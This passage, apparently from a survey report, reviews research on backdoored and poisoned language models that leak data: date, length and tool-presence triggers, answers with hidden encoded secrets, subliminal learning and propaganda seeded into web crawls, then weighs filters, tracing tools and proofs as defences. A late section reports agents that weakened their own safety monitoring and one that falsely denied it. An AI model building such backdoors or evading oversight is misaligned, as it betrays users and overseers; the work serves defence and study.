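The threshold doesn't apply generally, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 records for a different task and trigger. As with Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, adding clean examples didn't raise the number of poisoned ones needed. But all the clean conversations in *SilentCall* were dated to earlier years, so none showed the agent behaving normally in 2026. The runs therefore don't show how well the backdoor would work if the clean data also contained the trigger, as it often would with a naturally occurring trigger.

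Clean examples did help limit leaks without the trigger. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor leaked in no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. This would hardly be a problem for a pretraining attacker, because a web corpus contains far more clean text than poison.

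### The length of a conversation

Language models process each token along with its position, so they have information about the input's length. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used length as a trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. They trained open models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters, which sort news articles by topic, to give a fixed wrong answer when the input reached a certain length. The trigger worked on more than 96% of inputs that were long enough.

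In another experiment, a model was trained to reveal its confidential instructions once the input reached 64 tokens. It learned this threshold only roughly, revealing the instructions 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time from 67. It revealed instructions that had not appeared in its training data.

In the experiment closest to a leak without attacker input, Wen and colleagues used ordinary conversations that grew longer with each turn. The backdoored model, which they do not name, was supposed to write a request to email the conversation to the attacker. It did so correctly in 37% of 46 trials with conversations of 500 to 700 tokens, and in 75% of 32 trials with longer ones. With so few trials, the true rate above 700 tokens could plausibly be from about 58% to 87%. The researchers counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the results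 don't show that the model could copy all of it. They call the experiment a proof of concept, not a reliable way to steal data.

A threshold of 700 tokens is also too low to hide the backdoor in a working agent. That is about 500 words, and a coding agent may pass it when it opens its first file, so almost any realistic test would set off the leak. An attacker would need a threshold beyond the length of typical tests, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens, and the paper doesn't show that a model can learn one that long.

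Unlike *SilentCall*, the study tested clean examples that contain the trigger. In the news-sorting task, the researchers added 100 examples that were long enough to set off the backdoor but had correct answers. The backdoor's success rate fell only to 94.9% when the trigger was any length above the threshold, but to 78.1% when it was one exact length. Their usual training set had 300 poisoned examples, so poisoned examples probably still outnumbered the contradicting ones three to one. On the web, clean examples would vastly outnumber poisoned ones, because long documents are common and nearly all of them continue normally.

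### The presence of a command tool

Haryati and Zychlinski of the software security company JFrog chose a trigger that almost every coding agent meets. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter open model to leak a secret in its first turn if it had a tool for running commands. The victim only has to use the model as an agent. Someone who tries it as a plain chatbot before deployment sees nothing unusual. (The secret was a fake one made for the experiment.)

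The main test combined nine conditions, such as a missing secret or no network, with five formats for describing tools to the model. The fine-tuned model behaved as intended in all 45 combinations, including the five with no command tool, where it did not attempt the leak. Before fine-tuning, the model never attempted the leak in 24 runs. The fine-tuned model still attempted it in all 20 trials where the system prompt told it not to run anything of the kind.

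The rule was narrower than "leak if a command tool is available". Haryati and Zychlinski tested a sixth tool format, absent from the training data, with six different opening messages, trying each twice. Two of the messages set off the leak both times, and the other four never did. This limit would matter more to someone who poisons web text than to someone who publishes a finished model, because the poisoner can't be sure which format a future agent will use.

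The trigger is also easy to test for. A tester who gives the model a command tool and records what it runs should see the leak in the first conversation, whereas a trigger set to a future date would keep the leak hidden until then. But an agent with this backdoor leaks as soon as its owner starts using it, which may be all the attacker needs.

### How often the leaks occur without their trigger

The four teams that used topics, dates, length or tools as triggers all report low rates of false firing, but they measured these rates in very different ways.

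| Study | Test without the trigger | Share that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pei | 5,000 general questions for each setting | 0.8–1.2% for one-word triggers, 0.1–0.3% for longer ones |
| *SilentCall* | 1,000 of the same requests with an earlier year | 0.0–0.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 conversations under 500 tokens | 1.0% |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | Five runs with no command tool | 0% |

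The test in *SilentCall* is the most convincing because only the year changed. General questions rarely mention streaming or dementia, so Zhang and Pei's figures don't show how often their models would leak when a user asks a related question without the trigger words. Five runs without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate as high as 45%, although the experiment's other controls make a rate that high unlikely. Boisvert and colleagues judged stealth by whether the agents still completed their tasks, which doesn't measure how often the backdoor fires without its trigger.

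### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

A model can also leak data without calling a tool if the attacker can read what it writes. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Llama and Ministral families, to take a secret from their input and encode it in the wording of their answers. If a company used such a model to write public reports or reply to emails, an attacker who knew the scheme could recover the secret from the text. Every answer carries the data, so there is no trigger and no false triggering to measure. The model also doesn't need to memorize an address to send the data to.

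In the paper's main result, the better model transmitted a 32-bit secret, equivalent to four letters, perfectly in 87% of answers. According to the abstract, the prompts were held out from training, but the detailed results show 87% for prompts the model had seen in training and 56% for new ones. The secrets were new in both cases.

Meier and colleagues trained only on four-letter (32-bit) secrets, and real access keys are much longer. For secrets of 40 to 64 bits, the share of correct bits fell to between 80% and 88%. Even at 88%, a 40-bit secret would arrive intact less than 1% of the time if errors were independent. Meier and colleagues expect that more varied training would help. People who knew that some answers might contain hidden data identified them correctly about 80% of the time, often from odd spelling or capitalisation, but ordinary readers would have no reason to look.

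Another attack steals the data that a company uses to fine-tune a downloaded model. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to recite questions from their own training data when given a special instruction. If a company fine-tunes such a model on private questions and answers and then puts it online, the publisher of the original model can type the instruction and recover questions that the company wrote after the backdoor was installed.

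The researchers tried this with four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 5,000 private examples. In the best case they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word, or 94.9% if they already knew every word a question could begin with. They recovered much less from models without the backdoor. In one comparison using the same instruction on a 7-billion-parameter model, they recovered 39.6% of questions from the backdoored version and 9.1% from the clean one.

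A differently worded request still recovered 26.7%, which might alert a careful company. When the researchers used a nonsense phrase as the instruction instead, an ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% for a clean model. The attack works only if fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the users' questions, but this is the default in a popular training library.

This leak requires outside input, because the attacker has to query the finished model. But the result shows that a backdoor can reveal information that didn't exist when it was installed, even after the victim has trained the model further.

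### What these experiments leave open about web text

Someone who controls fine-tuning can make an agent leak. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in modern coding models that had already been through extensive post-training, then used a little reinforcement learning to restore the ability the models had lost in the process. Other work changes the network more directly, for example by reprogramming dormant neurons (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* has a separate grade for evidence from backdoors that researchers build themselves, and warns against treating such evidence as proof that any released model is malicious.

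These studies show that a model's weights can hold a rule such as "when the year is 2026, upload the credentials", but they don't show that web text can put the rule there. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually comes last in training, so no later training can erase the rule.

Some of the teams continued training on clean data, with very different results. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after thousands of clean examples, and one still worked 99.6% of the time after reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The models that received the clean examples had started with very heavily poisoned training data (25% or 50%). The success rate of Wen and colleagues' prompt-revealing backdoor fell to about 40% after training on an unrelated task. The hidden messages in *TrojanStego* were no longer recoverable after about 1,500 clean examples.

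A likely reason for the difference is that clean data contradicts some rules more often than others. Clean tasks almost never contain a planted trigger phrase, so they rarely contradict a rule that depends on one. The hidden-message scheme has no trigger and affects every answer, so every clean example contradicts it. If this is right, using a future date as a trigger is one of the more plausible ways to poison pretraining data, while using conversation length or hidden messages is among the least plausible.

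Three results would have to be repeated with poisoned pretraining data, followed by clean and realistic post-training, to close most of the gap.

- **A date trigger with a matched control.** Researchers could poison pretraining with prose about a future year, as Hu and colleagues did with folder paths, and then give the finished agent identical requests with different years. Their ordinary-path experiment lacked a comparison of this kind.
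- **A payload that moves private data.** Zhang and Pei's agents copied unfamiliar details into a request to a memorised address. Pretraining experiments have produced the two parts of this separately, in chatbots that repeat their prompts and agents that reproduce a fixed address. A pretraining version would have to combine them in one model.
- **A count of the documents needed.** The 161 runs in *SilentCall* would need a pretraining equivalent in which the clean text sometimes contains the trigger. If the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share, larger corpora would offer little protection against naturally occurring triggers.

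The tool trigger would also be worth testing, because existing results conflict. Haryati and Zychlinski's model mostly failed in a tool format it had not been trained on, while Hu and colleagues' agents learned a rule from prose and applied it in a format that the poison did not contain. An outsider's chances of success may depend on which result is more typical.

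## What has been observed in released models and on the web

As of December 2026, no published research or news report appears to show a released model leaking data because an outsider planted a backdoor in its pretraining data. Headlines about poisoned models often describe demonstrations. In one, covered in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear spent under $100 fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) until it reliably wrote code that attackers could exploit. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of editing a backdoor into a model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

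A possible exception is a backdoor in open-weight models announced in October 2026 and covered in The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). The headline could describe either a real attack or another demonstration, and it does not mention pretraining or stolen data.

### A backdoor that the developers planted

The closest thing to a real case is a harmless backdoor that developers added deliberately. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The pretraining data includes trigger sequences that make the models switch to French or German. The developers released the models so that others could study the backdoor. Souly and two colleagues helped supply the poisoned data.

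The smallest model switched language in about 90% of triggered tests, and the two larger ones did so in 98% to 99%. The trigger data made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens, or roughly a million tokens per model. That share is less than a third of the poison rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

These models were also trained on far more text per parameter than those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which used at most 40 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model was trained on at least 250 tokens per parameter, and its backdoor still worked almost every time. So training on a large amount of clean text doesn't reliably remove a simple backdoor with a rare trigger.

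The developers put the poison in these models themselves, so the models don't show whether an outsider's text would have passed the filters. Someone also has to supply the trigger, and switching languages is much easier for a model to learn than sending a password to an exact address.

### Text published in bulk for crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes far more articles than people are likely to read. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, cites investigations that counted over 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024, with the articles apparently meant to be used as AI training data. The model's developers excluded the network's domains from their corpus.

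Some of this text has reached Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council. That is 160 times the 250 documents that installed a gibberish backdoor, but 8% of the 500,000 that Hu and colleagues used in their main runs.

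Nobody has shown that models learned much from these pages during pretraining. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the researchers tried older material instead:

- The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times.
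- It reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced nothing from the main pages of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network. Those pages load their text with code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive held empty shells.

The Doppelgänger result shows that articles in the archive do not necessarily end up in a model. It doesn't rule out a weaker effect, because a model can learn a claim without memorising the article that made it. But it casts some doubt on DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models.

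The same audit found that press releases on Glassbridge sites did load as plain text, and that the model, given a company's name from one of them, reliably recalled the company's phone number and web address. This is a smaller finding, but it matters more for data theft because it shows that a released model had the recall a backdoor usually needs to work without outside input. However, the test only had a base model complete a press release, which is far from showing that an agent would send a secret to the address.

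Propagandists' plans also show that half a million documents is a realistic amount of text to publish. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg, describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. The agency planned networks of reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks to shape people's understanding of politics and what chatbots say about it. The German plan alone called for about 200,000 pages, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, and one stated aim was to "train" six AI platforms. A former US official quoted there thinks the agency's main route into chatbots was through search engines.

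A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim that it never learned in training. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to narrow questions that matched a Pravda story. The researchers attribute these results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

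Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported a much higher figure, with two models repeating contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers on contested topics. That study deliberately looked for data voids, so the two results conflict less than they seem. Both results mostly concern what chatbots find while answering, which is outside input at run time.

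The propaganda operations show that some organisations will pay for very large amounts of text in the hope of influencing a model they don't control. No published evidence shows that any of these operations planted a trigger or tried to make an agent act.

### Phrases seeded online

Some people have planted an odd phrase or an invented fact and later found a chatbot responding to it. It is again hard to tell whether the chatbot learned the text in training or found it through web search, but timing helps. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Training a large model takes weeks, so pretraining can't explain a response that fast.

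It is also unclear whether chatbots learned about "bixonimania" from training data or web search. The medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented this eye condition and described it in blog posts and two fake papers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains the design by citing Common Crawl's role in training, but also mentions that chatbots take in information from the live web. According to Futurism, chatbots were discussing the disease within weeks of the papers going online, which suggests they found it through search.

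Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) make a stronger claim for training in *Poison in the Pipeline*. They report that DeepSeek-R1, with no live web connection, dropped its safety rules in response to a prompt about jailbreak text on GitHub. They infer that the model had learned from that text, but they had no access to its training data. A similar phrase worked on Alibaba's Qwen, but that model had used web search to find the planted material. The security researcher Vitaly Simonovich told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection. Even if the DeepSeek claim is right, the user had to type the prompt, and the result was a rule-breaking answer to that user.

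Odd text can pass from training data into models by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to an error in AI training data. Nobody planted the term, and it has no trigger or payload beyond the phrase itself.

The observed case closest to theft is still from November 2024, when code written by ChatGPT sent a wallet key to a scammer, apparently without any backdoor.

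### Behaviour that looks like a trigger, and files that carry malware

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts named subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger, because ordinary words in a request change the model's code, and a tester who never used those words would miss the change. But the finding doesn't show that anyone intended the effect. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might degrade its performance on other tasks whenever those subjects come up. The less secure code also didn't send anything to anyone.

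Finding a backdoor trigger in a model doesn't establish that somebody planted it, because weaknesses that behave like triggers can also arise from harmless training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews work on these "natural backdoors", which earlier researchers had found in normally trained image, language and code models.

Malicious files on model-sharing sites are a current threat, but they work differently from a trained-in backdoor. Some file formats for model weights can also hold program code, which runs when someone loads the file. An attacker can use that code to steal passwords before the model produces any output. The attack doesn't depend on the model's training, and a scanner that looks for program code can find it without testing the model's behavior.

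### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary fault

Agents took many unauthorised actions in 2026 with no known poisoning, so a company whose agent has sent data to an unfamiliar server may not have a backdoor. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, reported by Fortune that month, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. If investigators had only a network log, they could mistake an unrequested message to an outside address for data leaked by a backdoor.

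OpenAI's cases show that a developer with full access to a model can't always explain its behavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. If ordinary agents often do strange things, an investigator may also mistake a real backdoor for over-eagerness.

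To recognise a leak caused by a trained-in backdoor, an investigator would first need a complete record of what the agent read and did. If the destination address appears in a file or web page that the agent opened, prompt injection is the more likely cause. If the address appears nowhere in the input, the model probably produced it from its weights, which is the most specific sign of such a backdoor.

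The next step is to run the same version of the model on the same input, then change one detail at a time until the behaviour stops. If the payload appears in 1.8% of attempts, as it did on average with Hu and colleagues' rare string, the investigator needs about 165 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the victim used a hosted model, the developer may have since replaced it.

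Reproducing a trigger does not show how the model acquired the backdoor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that when someone has edited a model's weights after training, reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. This won't work for poisoned pretraining data, because the developer's original weights already contain the backdoor. The investigator has to search the training corpus for documents that connect the trigger with the address. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, notes that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and that someone auditing an open model may never have had the training data. Common Crawl partly solves this for web text, because it keeps its copy of a page after the attacker takes the page down, and an outsider who knows the address can search for it there.

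Even a matching document might be an innocent tutorial with a demonstration server. To show intent, the investigator would want to know who controlled the address when the page went up, and whether many supposedly unrelated pages listed the same address. The victim has the agent's logs, the developer has the corpus, and the domain registrar has the ownership records, so probably none of them could make the case alone.

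### How much the absence of known cases counts for

A backdoor is meant to stay hidden, so one could argue that the lack of known cases means nothing. That goes too far. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of cases, that some widely used model carries a planted backdoor that leaks data. Let *q* be the probability that such a backdoor would have remained publicly unknown until now. Given that no case is known, the probability becomes

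*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

With an invented starting value of 20% for *p*, the absence of known cases lowers *p* only to about 18% if a backdoor would have stayed unknown with probability 90%, but to about 2% if that probability is 10%. The size of the drop depends on *q*, which differs greatly between attacks.

For a backdoor waiting for a date that hasn't arrived, *q* is close to 100%, because its victims could hardly have exposed it yet. It is also high for a backdoor whose trigger occurs at only a few companies, which may not notice a leak, just as the Indian organisations didn't notice the agents in their records. It is lower for a backdoor that fires in ordinary coding work at thousands of companies, because one careful victim could expose it. The absence of known cases is therefore fair evidence against widespread, active theft of this kind, but very weak evidence against a dormant or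 narrowly aimed backdoor.

The planted text is harder to hide than the behaviour it trains, because it has to be on public pages for a crawler to collect it. But Carlini and colleagues' search of image datasets and Khodayari and Acharya's search of Common Crawl would both have missed a rule about agents written as ordinary technical prose.

Few people may have tried this attack so far, because a thief can use prompt injection and see the result at once, whereas poisoned pretraining data takes months to have any effect and may have none. In that case, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence of what a patient, well-funded attacker could do.

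The record also covers only a short period. DFRLab thinks capable open-weight models may only now be training on Pravda's articles, years after the network began publishing. Poisoned text written for agents would reach models after a similar delay, so even a campaign that began in 2025 might have had little time to harm anyone.

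## How far inspecting the training data can show that it is safe

Planted text could be in a corpus long before it harms anyone, so a developer could look for it before training a model. To declare the corpus safe, they would have to show that no group of documents teaches a model to take some harmful action under some condition, and they would have to do so without knowing the condition, the action or the wording.

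A pretraining corpus is too large for a person to read, but software can read all of it, so size is only part of the difficulty of inspecting it. Olmo 3's corpus holds 3.87 billion documents, which would take one person more than 7,000 years at one minute each. Developers already run classifiers over every document to judge its language and quality.

Deciding what the software should look for is harder. A poisoned installation guide may differ from a legitimate one only in who controls the address it gives, which the text doesn't reveal. A developer could count the pages that name each address, but the addresses of popular software projects appear on far more than 250 pages. Hu and colleagues point out that their poison states its rule in ordinary prose, so a filter that searches for known patterns or anomalies has little to find.

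### How much a filter can afford to miss

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough, so suppose that a developer can safely let 100 through. If an attacker gets *N* documents as far as the filter, the recall it needs is

1 − 100 / *N*

| Planted documents that reach the filter | Recall needed to leave 100 |
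|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The attacker chooses how many poisoned documents to plant, so no fixed recall below 100% guarantees that a filter will stop the attack. But a good filter makes the attack harder. If the filter had 99.9% recall, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents to get 250 through, and that many documents with the same purpose are easier to notice.

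Inspection can miss more poisoned documents when the payload needs more of them to work. Hu and colleagues' main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents, so a filter that caught 99.5% of them would have left about 2,500. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, their largest agent wrote the attacker's command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each.

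A filter with high recall will also discard harmless documents, but this does little harm. If it discarded 0.1% of clean documents, Olmo 3 would lose about 3.9 million of its 3.87 billion. The first filters in the real pipeline had already removed about 85% of their input. Nobody would need to read the discarded documents, of which only about one in 15,000 would be poisoned if the attacker had planted 250. The loss would matter more if it fell on one subject. For example, a filter that removed most pages about installing software might make a coding agent worse at its job.

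A developer can accept many false alarms from a filter, but it is hard to make the filter recognise unfamiliar poison and to measure how much it misses. The developer can't count the missed documents directly, because it would have removed any it could recognise. It can instead plant poisoned test documents and see how many get through. If the filter catches all *n* of them, the developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 test documents without a miss.

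That test takes little effort, but it only covers poison similar to the test documents. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters while writing the poison, and would then keep only the documents that pass. The misses also wouldn't be independent. If one document gets past the filters because of its style, thousands in the same style probably will too.

### Poison that no single document reveals

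A filter that judges documents one at a time can catch poisoned data only if some documents look suspicious. In the pretraining attacks covered so far, each poisoned document contained both the trigger and the payload. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn a secret prompt and its response even if neither appears in full anywhere in the corpus.

The researchers designed the method for dataset owners who want to prove that someone trained on their data. The secret pair was a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten more. The researchers calculated how training on this pair would shift a clean model's weights, then used an optimiser to find other texts that would together shift them in a similar direction. They mixed these texts into the pretraining data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, where the texts made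 up 0.003% of the data.

They then gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 likeliest predictions. With five-token responses, every token passed for the largest model, 80% for the middle one and 20% for the smallest. A model that had not trained on the poison would have a probability below 10^−55 of matching the largest model's result by chance. This is overwhelming evidence that the largest model learned something, but it doesn't measure how often the model would write the response. A model that always ranked the right token twentieth would pass the test but almost never produce the sequence.

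As with Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, the amount of poison seemed to matter more than its share of the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison at about 150,000 tokens and increased the clean text for the middle model. Accuracy on one secret stayed at 25% when they doubled the clean text and fell to 20% when they quadrupled it.

The method has serious limits as an attack. The optimised texts are close to gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The sample printed in the paper also repeats short pieces of the response that a search for fragments might find. Further training on a billion clean tokens left the results unchanged, but nobody turned these models into assistants or agents. The attack also requires someone to supply the secret prompt.

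A short web address is about as long as the responses in this experiment. If someone made the texts read naturally, a model trained to steal data might learn an address that an investigator could never find by searching the corpus for it.

#### Harmless facts that combine

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the facts identified him by itself, but together they led the model to adopt a Hitler persona and give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

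In what researchers have called an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger as well as the behavior. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the first Terminator's murderous goals, although the training data contained only good ones.

The model could fill these gaps because it had already learned about Hitler and the films in pretraining. It would not have learned an attacker's web address that way, so a data-stealing backdoor of this kind would still need to get the address from somewhere, unless it posted the data publicly. Both experiments also used fine-tuning, so the planted examples were not mixed in with billions of other documents.

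Some filters can catch this kind of poisoned data when the attack is known in advance. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a description of the attack and asked it to screen two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, and it flagged all the poisoned examples in both. A real developer wouldn't have that description. A search for unusual word frequencies caught all the examples in the Hitler dataset but none in another about Israeli dishes. Inspecting the trained model may not make up for these limits, since *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports that its detector, which covered several other kinds of backdoor, missed inductive ones.

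#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection.

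*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students fine-tuned on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of other prompts. The rate for prompts with women's names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students.

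An outsider would struggle to use this against a web corpus. In the main experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a web page doesn't contain. A student trained only on the numbers themselves needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The teacher and student also had to start from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer a letter-counting skill between different base models and failed. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the attacker would have no matching teacher.

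Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning occurred with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

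Draganov and colleagues showed that a preference can pass through filtered training data between models that do not share a base model. They told a teacher model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, then fine-tuned other companies' models on the rest. Most of these models came to favour the target too.

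Word-frequency and language-model filters both caught every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word, but neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, even when given exact details of the attack. They flagged clean data about as often as the new poison. Rewriting every answer helped more than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. One model's rate of naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite fell from 78% to 24%, still well above the near-zero rate of clean models.

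This attack also looks unsuitable for web text, because its strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in 10,000. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and an outsider can't poison anywhere near that much of a pretraining corpus. The danger is greater for a developer who buys fine-tuning data or generates it with someone else's model.

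### Cleaner sources and fixed copies

Since filters may not recognise poisoned text, a developer can also limit who contributes to the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This reduces the number of people who can attack, but a trusted source can still contain an outsider's text, such as the timed edits that an attacker could insert into Wikipedia in Carlini and colleagues' study. A developer who used only vetted publishers would also have a much smaller corpus. Olmo 3, for example, takes 76% of its tokens from Common Crawl.

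Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the page they appear on. A developer could delete them during text extraction or filter them more strictly. This would largely close the route they measured, and losing most blog comments would probably do little harm. But on a question-and-answer site, the users' posts are the useful content. Treating comments separately also does nothing about whole pages or code repositories that the attacker publishes.

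They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. That wouldn't work for pages with no earlier copy, which include the 36% of pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl whose addresses it had never visited. An attacker who posted early enough could also wait until the text was no longer new.

Fixed snapshots with cryptographic hashes guard against changes after collection, but text poisoned before the hash was computed will pass every later check. Against this attack, snapshots are mainly useful once someone has found a backdoor, because a developer who kept the exact corpus can search it for the source and remove the poisoned documents before training a replacement model.

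### Tracing an output to training text

Software can now do part of that search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 3.2 billion documents used to train it. The tool sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by what follows, so it can find any phrase without scanning the whole corpus. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

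This tool is in some ways well suited to finding a data-stealing backdoor, because the model has to reproduce an address exactly. But the public version doesn't match phrases across a full stop, so it might split a web address into pieces. An investigator could instead search the underlying index for the whole address.

Exact matching works less well if the model changes the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens it fell far behind a method designed to tolerate such changes. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the matching document caused the output. An address might appear in 1,000 harmless pages and 250 poisoned ones, and the tool normally retrieves at most ten examples of each phrase.

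Other methods estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards a behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number sequences that passed on a preference for an animal. For one model that learned to prefer dogs, the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest had the same effect as the full dataset. The same method worked much worse for elephants, and the researchers found no consistent explanation. According to Liu and colleagues, these methods require too much computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

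All these tracing tools need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, so they can help explain a leak after someone has seen it but can't show in advance that a corpus is safe. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes a similar limit in existing methods for preventing subliminal learning, which require knowing what trait the data carries.

### Proofs about the data

A customer might also want proof that the developer trained the model on the corpus they claim. Cryptographers are working on this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a model was trained on a specific authorised dataset while keeping the dataset secret.

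The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights, so that neither can change unnoticed, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data. In principle, an auditor could learn how many documents contain a suspicious address without seeing any of them.

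Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that cryptographically proving the whole training process would take too much computation for modern large language models. Their method instead proves how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor chose after the developer had fixed the weights. The proof took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that it covered. The method does not verify anything about the training data, and it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor's texts contained the trigger.

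Even a complete proof that was easy to produce would only establish where the data came from. It could rule out an employee secretly adding documents or editing the weights afterwards. But if the poison came from the web, the developer could truthfully prove that they trained on exactly the corpus they declared, even though that corpus contained the poison. Showing that the data is harmless also requires knowing what harmful data looks like.

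### What outsiders can check

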